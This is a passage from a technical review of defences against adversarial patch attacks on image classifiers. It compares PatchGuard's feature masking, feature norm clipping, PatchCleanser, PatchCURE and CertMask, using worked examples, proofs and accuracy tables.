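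surviving margin > true-class evidence in the highest remaining window,

for every patch position and every rival.

For the plain sum, the right-hand side is k(h − l), where k is again the number of locations in the affected window. This value is the same for every image, while PatchGuard's depends on how concentrated the image's evidence is. If all scores lie between 0 and h, the scores in any window sum to at most kh. Given the same scores, the mask therefore certifies every image that a plain sum clipped to between 0 and h certifies, and often more.

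### A row of eight locations

Suppose a classifier has eight locations in a row and a patch touches two neighbouring ones. The made-up scores below show what the mask does when the patch covers locations 1 and 2.

| Class and situation | Scores at locations 1 to 8 | Locations masked | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class, clean | 6, 6, 2, 5, 5, 1, 4, 4 | 1 and 2 | 21 |
| Rival, clean | 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 3, 1, 1 | 6 and 7 | 5 |
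| Rival, patch raises both scores | 1000, 1000, 2, 1, 0, 3, 1, 1 | 1 and 2 | 8 |
| Rival, patch stays below the highest window | 3, 0, 2, 1, 0, 3, 1, 1 | 6 and 7 | 7 |
| Rival, patch raises one score | 0, 1000, 2, 1, 0, 3, 1, 1 | 2 and 3 | 6 |
| True class, patch erases its evidence | 0, 0, 2, 5, 5, 1, 4, 4 | 4 and 5 | 11 |
| True class, no lower bound | −1000, −1000, 2, 5, 5, 1, 4, 4 | 4 and 5 | −1989 |

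The rival class has 8 points outside the patch, and no attack can raise its score above 8. In the worst case, the true class loses 12 of its 33 points to the patch and 10 to the mask, which leaves 11, so it still wins. The true class also leads by at least 3 points at the other six patch positions, so the image is certified.

With a plain sum and a clip range of 0 to 10, the same image would need a surviving margin above 2 × 10 = 20, and it has 13. Lowering the cap to 6, the highest score in the image, would reduce the requirement to 12 and certify the image. But a defender has to choose one cap for all images in advance, while the mask adjusts to each image. Without a lower bound, the true class loses by almost 2,000 points despite the mask, as the last row shows.

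### Masking only suspicious windows

A threshold above zero spares clean images from unnecessary masking, but it gives the attacker some room. If the mask does not act, the patch's window holds at most a share T of the rival's total, so e ≤ T(t + e). Solving for e gives e ≤ tT/(1 − T), and the rival's final score is at most

t + tT/(1 − T) = t/(1 − T).

This is the general form of the limit. It requires the lower bound for rival classes too, because negative scores could make the total close to zero or negative, and a window's share of that total would then mean little.

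Xiang and colleagues varied T for BagNet-17 on ImageNette with a 2% patch. The second column gives 1/(1 − T), the factor by which the limit on a rival grows.

| T | Limit on a rival, relative to t | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | False detections on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 94.2% | 79.9% | 22.9% |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 95.3% | 68.0% | 0.7% |
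| 0.6 | 2.5 | 95.5% | 38.7% | 0.05% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 95.5% | 6.2% | 0% |
| 1 | no limit | 95.5% | 0% | 0% |

Masking every image lowers clean accuracy by half a point compared with never masking, and it gives by far the most certificates. The threshold T matters even more on CIFAR-10, where raising it from 0 to 0.2 cut certified accuracy against a 2.4% patch from 47.3% to 14.8%.

Clean accuracy is lowest at T = 0.2 on both datasets, probably because the mask then removes evidence from some classes but not others, whereas at T = 0 every class loses a window. A true class with concentrated evidence exceeds the threshold and loses its highest-evidence window, while a rival class with thinly spread evidence keeps all of its evidence.

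The certified figures for thresholds between 0 and 1 may be somewhat too high, because the proof has a gap. Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker does best by erasing the true class's evidence in the patch's window. With a positive threshold, adding evidence can lower the true class's score more than erasing it, because the added evidence can trigger a mask that would otherwise stay off. Suppose T = 0.4, the patch touches three neighbouring locations, and the true class has 20 points outside them, with no window holding more than 8. If the patch erases the evidence in its own locations, the mask stays off and the class keeps 20 points. But if the next two locations on one side of the patch hold 3 points each, the attacker can put 4 points in the patch location nearest them. The window covering those three locations then holds 10 of 24 points, about 42%, so the mask removes it and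 leaves 14. Subtracting the highest window in the proof, whether or not its share exceeds T, would close the gap but certify fewer images. The default of T = 0 is unaffected.

### What PatchGuard certifies

Xiang and colleagues applied the mask to BagNet-17 and to the column classifier from de-randomized smoothing. The last column gives the column classifier's certified accuracy with Levine and Feizi's original vote and proof.

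| Dataset | Patch | BagNet-17 with mask, clean | BagNet-17 with mask, certified | Columns with mask, clean | Columns with mask, certified | Columns without mask, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 55.1% | 32.3% | 44.1% | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% | 43.6% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 54.1% | 19.7% | 43.0% | 12.5% | 11.2% |
| ImageNette | 1% | 95.2% | 89.0% | 92.3% | 83.1% | 82.3% |
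| ImageNette | 2% | 95.0% | 86.7% | 92.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |
| ImageNette | 3% | 94.8% | 83.0% | 92.1% | 76.8% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 84.5% | 63.8% | 84.7% | 69.2% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 83.9% | 47.3% | 84.6% | 57.7% | 56.2% |

Clean accuracy stays within about two points of the undefended BagNet-17 throughout. Removing one window seldom changes a BagNet's prediction. When Xiang and colleagues removed a 6 × 6 window from the undefended BagNet-17 at every possible position, average accuracy on ImageNette fell only from 95.9% to 95.8%. At least one position produced a wrong prediction for 7.3% of the images, compared with 4.1% misclassified with nothing removed. On CIFAR-10 these shares were 27.0% and 14.6%, so many more images depend on one particular window. The certificate requires more than this test, since the true class must still win after losing the evidence from two windows.

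The mask adds little running time, about 4.5 milliseconds per ImageNette image for BagNet-17.

The best receptive field size depends on the dataset. Against a 2% patch on ImageNette, BagNet-33 certified 86.0% of images, BagNet-17 certified 86.7% and BagNet-9 certified 82.8%. BagNet-33 had the highest clean accuracy, 96.3%, and its certified accuracy was only 0.7 points below BagNet-17's. On CIFAR-10, the smallest receptive field certified the most images against larger patches. With an 8-pixel patch, which covers 6.2% of the image, BagNet-9 certified 37.5% and BagNet-33 only 20.6%, although BagNet-9's clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

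### The share that comes from training

After ordinary training, Xiang and colleagues trained each BagNet in these results for another 20 passes through the data, with a 6 × 6 mask over the region that held the most evidence for the true class. The network had to learn to recognise an object without its most informative part. They call this provable adversarial training because it imitates a step in the proof, although it removes only one window and the proof removes two.

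PatchGuard also reports results without the extra training. Clipped BagNet was trained ordinarily too, so these results can be compared with it to assess the mask alone.

| Dataset and patch | Clipped BagNet, certified | Mask, ordinary training | Mask, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% | 7.1% | 13.3% | 26.0% |
| ImageNette, 2% | 60.9% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 9.3% | 31.7% | 47.3% |

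Nearly all of the improvement over Clipped BagNet on ImageNette comes from replacing the clip with the mask, but on ImageNet two thirds of it comes from training. With ordinary training, the masked BagNet certifies slightly fewer ImageNet images than de-randomized smoothing's 14.0% and far fewer than BagCert's 22.7%, so PatchGuard's lead there depends on the training. This dependence also helps explain why BagCert looked better in Metzen and Yatsura's comparison. The May 2020 version of PatchGuard certified 14.4% with BagNet-17 and 17.7% with columns.

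With the extra training, clean accuracy rose by 0.2 points on ImageNet, 1.1 on ImageNette and 1.3 on CIFAR-10, probably because PatchGuard masks clean images too and the network had now been trained on masked evidence. The same training could be applied to Clipped BagNet, which might then also certify more images. Xiang and colleagues did not include a Clipped BagNet trained this way, so comparing the table's last column with its first overstates the mask's advantage over clipping.

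The column classifier gives a cleaner test of the mask because it cannot have the extra training, which would take too long if the scores for all columns had to be computed at every step. With the mask and its proof, certified accuracy rose by 0.3 to 2.0 points. Some of this small gain may come from the proof, which, unlike Levine and Feizi's, takes the patch's location into account. The mask has much less to add here than it does for BagNet because column votes already lie between 0 and 1, while BagNet's logits have no built-in upper limit.

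### Logits, confidences and votes

PatchGuard can mask confidences or votes instead of logits. A location's confidences are the probabilities it assigns to the classes, and its vote is 1 for its top class and 0 for all others. Both lie between 0 and 1, so neither needs clipping. Xiang and colleagues compared all three kinds of evidence on ImageNette with a 1% patch.

| Evidence | BagNet-17, clean | BagNet-17, certified | Columns, clean | Columns, certified |
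|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 95.2% | 89.0% | 92.4% | 76.9% |
| Confidences | 87.9% | 80.5% | 92.3% | 83.1% |
| Votes | 85.7% | 77.3% | 91.9% | 82.5% |

BagNet does best with the unbounded evidence and the column classifier with the bounded kinds. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to training. BagNet learns to classify images from its averaged logits, so a location showing bare sky can have small logits for every class and hardly affect the result. Turning the logits into a vote gives that location as much weight as one showing a face. The column classifier learns to classify each column separately, so its probabilities are meaningful for single columns, but its training doesn't make logits comparable in size across columns.

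The clean accuracies suggest that the bounds affect the two networks differently. When confidences replace logits, BagNet's certified accuracy falls by 8.5 points and its clean accuracy by 7.3, so most of the loss comes from failing to recognise the object even without a patch. The column classifier has almost the same clean accuracy with either, yet confidences certify 6.2 points more. Its logits probably concentrate too much evidence in a few neighbouring columns, which the patch and the mask can both remove. The difference grows with patch size, and at 3% the column classifier certifies 76.8% with confidences and 61.6% with logits.

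Xiang and colleagues report that BagNet also did not perform well when retrained to average bounded evidence, whether confidences or votes. This failure does not extend to all bounded evidence, since BagCert's networks learn to add up zeros and ones, though they had a different loss and let a location vote for several classes.

### Certificates for the top five classes

The same two limits also give top-five certificates, by the count of threatening rivals already described for Clipped BagNet. Xiang and colleagues report these results for the masked BagNet-17 on ImageNet:

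| The true class is in the | Clean accuracy, 2% mask | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 1 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| top 2 | 65.5% | 48.3% | 43.8% | 38.2% |
| top 3 | 70.8% | 52.2% | 48.7% | 44.1% |
| top 4 | 74.2% | 53.9% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| top 5 | 76.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 49.6% |

Against a 2% patch, certified accuracy rises by 17.8 points when the guarantee is relaxed from the top class to the top two, and by only 9.1 more when it is relaxed to the top five. For roughly one image in six, the proof guarantees that the true class ranks in the top two but not that it ranks first. ImageNet has many pairs of similar classes, such as related dog breeds, which may account for a good part of these images. Enlarging the patch from 1% to 3% lowers certified accuracy by 12.5 points for the top class but by only 5.2 for the top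 five.

### Choosing the mask's size and shape

The defender must choose the mask before knowing the patch. A mask that is too small loses the guarantee, so it is safer to choose one that is too large. A certificate against a large patch also covers smaller ones, but Xiang and colleagues derive a tighter limit for an oversized mask. When the mask is larger than the patch's window, covering the patch also removes some of the rival's clean evidence around it, so the rival falls below t.

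On ImageNette, a mask made for a 3% patch certifies 83.0% of images against patches up to that size. Against a 1% patch, the tighter limit raises this to 87.1%, compared with 89.0% for a mask made for that size. Clean accuracy differs by 0.4 points between the two masks.

The mask can also be a rectangle. Certified accuracy on ImageNette stayed between 78.0% and 80.7% for patches of about 2,200 pixels (4.5% of the image) in shapes from 16 × 144 to 144 × 16. The masked BagNet therefore withstands long, thin patches, which defeat column votes. However, Xiang and colleagues fitted the mask to each shape, so a defender would need to know roughly what shape to expect. A square mask wide enough for a 144-pixel strip would remove most of the map.

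Very large patches are a problem for any classifier because they can hide the object. With a 96-pixel patch, which covers 18% of the image, PatchGuard still labelled 91.1% of clean ImageNette images correctly and certified 50.7%.

For several patches at once, Xiang and colleagues suggest removing the individual locations with the highest evidence for each class instead of one window. If the mask removes as many locations as the patches can touch, a rival class's evidence still cannot exceed its clean evidence outside the patched locations. The true class usually loses more evidence than it would with a single window, because its strongest locations can be anywhere on the map, so fewer images can be certified. The paper gives no results for this variant. In PatchGuard++, a later extension, Xiang and colleagues use masks on the feature map to detect an attack, a weaker goal than recovering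 the right label.

### Adding an upper bound to the mask

PatchGuard's algorithm accepts a finite upper bound as a setting, but Xiang and colleagues report no experiment that combines the mask with a finite cap on logits. With the mask, they set the bound to infinity on every dataset, and they tested finite caps only without the mask. The May 2020 version says that masking did much better than clipping or taking the median, but it gives no figures and compares the methods as alternatives. Masked evidence had a finite maximum only in the runs that used confidences or votes, which also change the evidence in other ways.

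The proof for T = 0 implies that a cap above the highest clean score would change no certificate, because the two limits depend only on clean scores outside the patch. Reducing local scores cannot increase what is left after masking, so a cap below the highest clean score cannot raise the true class's guaranteed score and could help only by reducing a rival class's evidence.

The lack of an upper bound might matter for a photograph of a church with a garbage truck parked in front, since both are ImageNette classes. A few locations on the truck may have very large logits for "garbage truck". On the clean image the mask removes many of these logits, but a patch elsewhere can cause the mask to cover a different area, leaving them all in place. A cap would shrink them, along with any equally large logits for "church". On most photographs, though, the labelled object probably has the largest logits,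 so a cap would probably reduce the evidence for the true class more than the evidence for other classes.

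## Feature norm clipping: capping hidden activations without a guarantee

The certified defences described so far either use a network with small receptive fields or run a network on many partial views. Feature norm clipping instead keeps an ordinary network, such as ResNet-50, and limits the size of its hidden activations. Yu, Chen and colleagues designed it in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (2021) to counter universal patches, which are single patterns that work on many images and at many positions, like the toaster sticker.

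The feature vector at a location in a feature map is the list of numbers there, and its norm is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. In the last feature map, the local logit for a class is the norm of the feature vector times the norm of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, plus a constant. Training fixes the weights and a cosine cannot exceed 1, so the extreme logits that patches create in ResNet-50 require feature vectors with large norms.

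Yu and colleagues confirmed this by placing patches that covered 5% of the image, about 50 pixels wide, at random positions in ImageNet photographs. The longest vector in ResNet-50's last feature map was clearly longer in attacked images than in clean ones. The change was largest at the centre of the patch and shrank with distance from it.

### Why universal patches produce long vectors

A location depends more on some pixels in its receptive field than on others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much an output changes when one input pixel changes slightly. A central pixel reaches the output through many more paths than a pixel at the edge, so influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. The region with noticeable influence is called the effective receptive field.

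With 3 × 3 kernels, equal weights and a stride of 1, 25 layers give a receptive field 51 pixels wide, in which pixel influence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 4 pixels. With 100 layers, the field is 201 pixels wide, but the standard deviation only doubles to about 8. Yu and colleagues measured an effective radius of 71 pixels for ResNet-50, whose full field is 483 pixels wide.

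A patch therefore changes a few vectors a lot and the rest only slightly. But ResNet-50 averages all the vectors before choosing a class, so the few strongly changed vectors must outweigh the others. Let uᵢ be the clean vector at location i and vᵢ the change that the patch causes there. Yu and colleagues assume that the weight vectors of the true class and the attacker's target are equally long and at right angles. They also assume that every clean vector points exactly towards the true class and every change points in the attacker's best direction. The attack then succeeds only if

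√2 · (average length of vᵢ) > average length of uᵢ.

The √2 appears because the best direction both raises the target's score and lowers the true class's score. The average change must therefore be at least 0.71 times as long as the average clean vector. If the largest change is c times the average change, this minimum ratio becomes 0.71c for the largest change. For ResNet-50 and a 5% patch, Yu and colleagues calculated it as 2.2, which implies that c is about 3.1. The measured ratio exceeded 2.2 in 99.2% of the tested images.

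This minimum is an estimate that assumes perfect alignment. The required change is smaller if the clean vectors are not perfectly aligned with the true class, and larger if the patch is not perfectly aligned. These errors partly cancel, so the good agreement doesn't show that either alignment assumption is accurate.

The effect builds up through the network. At the ends of ResNet-50's four stages, the change at the patch averaged 1.05, 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39 times the length of the average clean vector.

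### The clipping layer

The clipping layer computes the average length m of all the vectors in a feature map. It then shortens every vector longer than αm to exactly that length and leaves the others alone:

clipped uᵢ = uᵢ · min(1, αm / length of uᵢ).

The setting α is between 1.0 and 1.2 in the main experiments. The threshold αm differs for every image and layer. Clean images can also have long vectors, so the clipping layer shortens some of the evidence for real objects.

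Shortening a location's vector in the last feature map scales all its class scores by the same factor, apart from the constants, so the location has less influence but the same class still scores highest. For example, if a location scores 30 for "toaster" and 10 for "banana", halving the vector's length gives 15 and 5. Clipping the class scores themselves can remove the lead, since limiting each score to between 0 and 5 gives 5 for both classes.

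Yu and colleagues insert a clipping layer after every module of the network, which for ResNet-50 means after every residual block. The layers have no weights to train, so the defender only has to run the training data through the modified network to update the statistics it uses to rescale activations. The clipping adds about 5% to ResNet-50's computation.

### Accuracy under attack

Yu and colleagues tested three networks on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10, using Brown and colleagues' original attack and LaVAN. The attacker knew about the clipping and optimised the patch against the clipped network, with "toaster" as the target on ImageNet and "dog" on CIFAR-10. The table gives the LaVAN results, with α = 1.1 on ImageNet and 1.2 on CIFAR-10. On the clipped networks, results for the original attack were within one point of these.

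| Network and dataset | Clean, no defence | Clean, clipped | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.3% | 59.5% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 77.9% | 74.3% | 0.3% | 59.0% |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 71.6% | 65.5% | 4.8% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 92.7% | 27.2% | 54.9% |

Clipping lowers ResNet-50's clean accuracy by only 2.8 points, far less than replacing it with BagNet does. Under the same LaVAN attack, ResNet-50 with Local Gradient Smoothing kept 0.6% accuracy. Digital Watermarking kept 32.7%, but its clean accuracy was only 42.4%.

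Yu and colleagues also applied PatchGuard's mask to ordinary networks, with a window size of 4. On ResNet-50, it reached 67.0% clean accuracy and 31.6% accuracy under the LaVAN attack. On CIFAR-10, it did as well as clipping. This version has no certificate either, because a patch can affect more of an ordinary network's feature map than the mask removes.

Clipping can be combined with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on images with simulated patches kept 44.8% accuracy under LaVAN, and adding clipping raised this to 67.3%.

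Further tests on ResNet-50 used α = 1.0, which gave 58.3% accuracy under LaVAN. With other target classes, accuracy ranged from 55.7% to 63.3%. A patch four times as wide as it was high lowered accuracy to 55.4%, as the theory predicts for a patch whose influence is less concentrated. Optimising the patch for a single image lowered accuracy to 50.6%. The explanation based on universal patches doesn't cover this case, and Yu and colleagues leave open why clipping still helps.

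This attacker was weaker than the usual threat model allows, because even the single-image patch had to work at any position. The 59.5% accuracy on ImageNet is much higher than the 19.7% that PatchGuard certifies with BagNet-17 against a 3% patch, but only PatchGuard's figure is guaranteed.

### Why capped vectors give no certificate

Suppose that the layer used a fixed maximum length B instead of αm, and only in the last feature map. Apart from the constants, the true class's lead over a rival at one location would then lie between −D and D, where D is B times the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The earlier argument for clipped scores gives a similar condition:

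sum of leads outside the affected window > kD,

where k is the number of locations that the patch can touch.

A fixed cap on vector length could therefore support a certificate in a network with small receptive fields. As with clipped scores, no image can be certified once k reaches half the number of locations in the map. In ResNet-50, k equals the full 49 locations, so the left side is 0 and the right side is 49D.

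The other networks have the same problem. The software library *receptive field* lists a receptive field width of 1,311 pixels for Inception-V3 and 315 for MobileNet-V1, the predecessor of the version that Yu and colleagues tested. Both are wider than the images these networks usually classify.

The effective receptive field is much smaller than the full one, but it can't replace it in a proof. Luo and colleagues' bell curve describes the average effect of small pixel changes, and every pixel in the full field has some influence. An attacker can make large changes chosen for their unusually strong effect at a distance. A proof would need a limit on how much any patch could affect each location. Chiang and colleagues' interval bounds provide one, but Yu and colleagues point out that these bounds get looser as a network gets deeper, which makes them hard to use on ResNet or Inception.

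The adaptive threshold creates another problem because the patch can change the average length m. A patch that raises m can leave distant vectors unclipped, and one that lowers m can shorten them. Every clipped vector therefore depends on the whole image, even in a BagNet, but the certificate requires the scores outside the affected window to stay exactly the same. The cap also has no fixed upper limit, since longer vectors at the patch raise the threshold.

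For example, in a made-up map of 49 locations, a patch gives some vectors a length of 1,000, while the others have length 1. The table shows the length of the patched vectors after repeated clipping with α = 1.1 and no other layers in between.

| Locations the patch controls | After one clip | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 49 | 23.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 25 of 49 | 562 | 316 | 178 |
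| 49 of 49 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When the patch controls one location, a single clip leaves that location's vector much too long, but two more clips bring it close to normal. This may partly explain why Yu and colleagues found that accuracy under attack fell with too few clipping layers. When the patch controls every location, all the vectors are equally long, so none is above 1.1 times the average and clipping does nothing. In a real network, the layers between the clips can also lengthen the vectors again.

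Yu and colleagues treat the effect of one vector on the clipping of another as approximately zero when they analyze the layer's gradients. That is reasonable for a small change at one location, but a proof must also cover large changes at many locations.

### Later tests of the method

Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) retested feature norm clipping in *DIFFender* while evaluating their own defence, which uses an image-generating model to find and repaint patches. They used 512 ImageNet images that each undefended network classified correctly, so the undefended networks' accuracy before any attack was 100%. They adapted the attacks to each defence.

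| Network | Attack | No defence | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | Brown and colleagues' attack | 0.0% | 61.3% |
| Inception-V3 | LaVAN | 8.2% | 64.8% |
| Swin-S, a transformer | Brown and colleagues' attack | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| Swin-S, a transformer | LaVAN | 3.5% | 7.4% |

Clipping works on the convolutional network but hardly helps the transformer. Kang and colleagues attribute this to clipping being designed for convolutional feature maps, and *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) gives the same explanation. On face recognition, clipping made results worse. Against one attack that also optimises the patch's position, accuracy fell from 56.3% without a defence to 39.8% with clipping.

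The results for Inception-V3 provide weaker support than they seem to. In the same tests, Local Gradient Smoothing kept 55.5% accuracy against Brown and colleagues' attack, while Yu and colleagues had measured 1.2% for the same network and defence. The tests used different images, but a gap this large suggests that Kang and colleagues' attack was much weaker.

Yu, Chen and colleagues developed the method further in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (2025). The code, published by jschenthu as *FNS*, compares clipping with two other ways to suppress long vectors. It also applies these methods to object detection, with patches covering 8% of the image and a looser clipping threshold of 1.35 times the average length.

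The clearest evidence against the method has since come from object detection. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) attacked Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, with patches that hide people from it. They measured average precision, which falls when a detector misses people or draws false boxes. When the patch was the usual size, with sides a fifth of the diagonal of the box around the person, the detector scored above 53% with clipping and 37.3% without it. When they made the patch 1.5 times as wide and optimised it against the clipping, the advantage disappeared. The clipped detector still scored over 60% against patches of the larger size that were optimised without accounting for the clipping, so a test using only those patches would have missed the failure.

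A larger patch raises the average vector length that sets the clipping threshold. It also spreads its influence over more locations, so the attack can succeed with less extreme vectors. In Yu and colleagues' formula, c falls towards 1 as the influence becomes more even, and the largest change to a vector then needs to be only 0.71 times as long as an average clean vector. The formula describes classifiers that average over the whole image, so it applies only loosely to detectors.

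Zhang, Hu and colleagues next dressed simulated people in patterned clothes. The clipped detector scored 89.05% when the pattern was random and 0.91% when it was optimised against the clipping. They also printed the optimised pattern on a real shirt and trousers for two actors, and the clipped detector missed the wearer in 99.2% of the video frames. It still missed the wearer in 95.3% of frames when the clothes were designed against the undefended detector, so a real attacker may not need to know about the clipping.

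## PatchCleanser and later defences that mask pixels

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal first posted *PatchCleanser* in 2021. It covers parts of the image with blank squares, at least one of which hides the whole patch, and compares the labels that an ordinary classifier gives to the masked images. It does not bound any score or feature.

### Two rounds of masks

At least one mask must cover the whole patch, wherever it is. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, masks of width p + s − 1 are enough, because a patch that sticks out of one mask fits inside the next. The default 6 × 6 grid has 36 masks. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, each mask is 64 pixels wide and covers 8% of the image.

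In the first round, PatchCleanser classifies the image once under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise it tests each mask whose label differs from the most common one. It keeps that mask in place, adds each mask in the set in turn as a second mask, and classifies each result. If all these labels match the one from the first mask alone, it returns that label. If they don't all match for any of the tested masks, it returns the most common label from the first round.

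One round of masking would not be enough, because the attacker can influence the label of every masked image in which the patch is still visible. If a single label differs from the rest, it may be the correct one, from the only mask that hides the patch, or a wrong one that the attacker caused while leaving the others correct.

PatchCleanser certifies a clean image if the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. To see why this is sufficient, let A be a mask that hides the patch. The attacked and clean images are identical once A is applied to both.

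- If all first-round labels agree, they agree with A's label, which is right.
- If some mask B gives a wrong dissenting label, adding A hides the patch and brings back the right label. The labels under B then disagree, so PatchCleanser discards B.
- If the most common label is wrong, A is one of the dissenters. Every second mask on top of A leaves the label right, so PatchCleanser returns the right label before it can fall back on the most common one.

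The proof does not require a clip bound because a masked pixel cannot affect the classifier's prediction. It also relies on no assumptions about the images in which the patch is visible, so the defender can use any classifier, including one whose features each depend on the whole image.

The classifier must instead recognise the object with up to 16% of the image hidden, wherever the two masks fall. This can fail on traffic signs. Saxena and colleagues put one mask on signs classified by a small, normally trained convolutional network. Masks at the border caused errors on about 3% of signs, and the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in their test was certified, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits.

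The main drawback is the number of times the network must run. A clean image usually needs 36 runs, plus a few more rounds of 36 if the predictions differ between masks. Certification always checks every pair of masks, which Saxena and colleagues count as 666 runs, 630 for pairs of different masks and 36 for single masks.

### Results on ImageNet

With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly, less than one percentage point below the undefended network, and certified 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image. The table compares these results with those of the defences that limit local evidence, and includes the running times that *PatchCleanser* reports.

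| Defence | What it does to the evidence | Clean | Certified | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | clips local scores | 49.5% | 7.1% | 12 |
| BagCert | turns local scores into 0 or 1 | 45.3% | 22.7% | 14 |
| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | masks local scores | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 |
| PatchCleanser with a transformer | masks pixels | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 |

PatchCleanser certifies more images than any of the other defences labels correctly. Some of this lead comes from the choice of classifier, since PatchCleanser certified only 53.0% of images with a 50-layer ResNet, but that is still twice as many as PatchGuard certified.

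Using fewer masks saves time, but each mask then has to be larger. At 79 milliseconds per image, clean accuracy was still 82.7%, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. Larger patches also require larger masks. PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of images against a 64-pixel patch and 20.5% against a 112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the image.

The same proof works for other attackers if, for each attack they could make, at least one mask in the set covers all the altered pixels. Six mask shapes are enough to cover any rectangle with 1% of the image's pixels. On 500 images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against these rectangles, compared with 68.2% against squares alone. For two 1% patches, each mask becomes a pair of squares and the certificate has to check four squares at a time. Certified accuracy in that case was 45.8%.

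### PatchCURE: masking partway through the network

*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces PatchCleanser's computation by combining masking with small receptive fields. The first part of the network runs once per image and has small receptive fields, so a patch can affect only a limited block of its features. The defence then applies PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking to blocks of the feature map, and only the remaining layers run again for each mask. Splitting the network before the first layer gives PatchCleanser itself, while splitting it just before the averaging means that only the averaging and the final linear layer run again.

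They gave a transformer small receptive fields by letting each square of the image exchange information only with the others in its group, such as a strip 16 pixels wide. The table gives their ImageNet results for a 2% patch.

| Defence | Clean | Certified | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without a defence | 83.7% | 0% | 192 |
| PatchCURE, 16-pixel strips, masks after the last layer | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182 |
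| PatchCURE, BagNet-17, masks after the last layer | 65.4% | 44.1% | 115 |
| PatchCURE, 32-pixel strips, masks halfway | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34 |
| PatchCleanser, faster setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

PatchCleanser's figures are slightly lower here because this transformer did not have the extra training images used in the original tests.

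Clipped BagNet, BagCert and PatchGuard, which all use small receptive fields, ran at 177 to 182 images per second in the same comparison, more than 80 times as fast as PatchCleanser's most robust setting. But the fastest versions of PatchCURE match that speed without clipping, and the version with 16-pixel strips has a certified accuracy 21 percentage points higher than PatchGuard's.

Better training explains some of that lead. The BagNet-17 that Xiang, Wu and colleagues trained reached 67.3% clean accuracy without a defence, compared with 56.5% in the PatchGuard experiments. The older defences were tested on the older networks, so their figures probably understate what clipping could certify with a BagNet trained today.

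The two-mask test also has an advantage that does not depend on training. Suppose a classifier simply adds up local scores, and the masks can cover any window that a patch can affect. Masking the patch's window leaves the surviving margin, and masking a second window removes whatever lead the true class has there. The image passes if

surviving margin > true class's lead in any second window,

for every patch position and every rival, counting only the part of the second window outside the first. The clip test has k(h − l) on the right-hand side, which is the largest lead that a window of k clipped scores could possibly hold. Given the same scores, two masks therefore certify every image that clipping certifies, and the proof needs neither l nor h.

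In the earlier row of eight locations, with the patch on locations 1 and 2, the surviving margin is 13. The two-mask test requires a margin above 9, PatchGuard's test requires one above 10, and a plain sum clipped between 0 and 6 requires one above 12.

### CertMask: a higher figure from one round

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) drops the second round of masking. It places the masks so that several of them, six in the main experiments, hide any possible patch. If all the masked images get the same label, CertMask returns it. Otherwise it returns a label that occurs exactly six times, or the most common label if none does. With a transformer on ImageNet, the paper reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy against a 2% patch. The certified accuracy is 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's and appears to be the highest published for this setting.

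This figure probably does not guarantee the right label. The theorems in Lyu and colleagues' appendix concern only how many masks hide a patch, and the rule for choosing the label can fail. Suppose the six images without the patch get the label "dog", and the patch changes all the others except one to "cat". "Dog" then occurs seven times, no label occurs exactly six times, and CertMask returns "cat". This could happen without the attacker planning it, because a mask that hides most of the patch may leave too little of it to fool the classifier.

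Correct labels under each mask applied alone do support a weaker guarantee. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* that any patch that makes the classifier wrong will then cause the labels for the masked and unmasked images to disagree. The system can raise an alarm, but it cannot necessarily recover the right label. Xiang, Wu and colleagues list two defences with this weaker guarantee at 74.3% and 74.6% on ImageNet, close to CertMask's 75.5%. CertMask's figure may therefore include images on which an attack would be detectable rather than harmless.

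In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, the best figure for a defence that recovers the label is 64.9%, from a transformer trained with Greedy Cutout, which hides parts of the training images. That figure is a safer benchmark than 75.5% until someone proves that CertMask's rule works.

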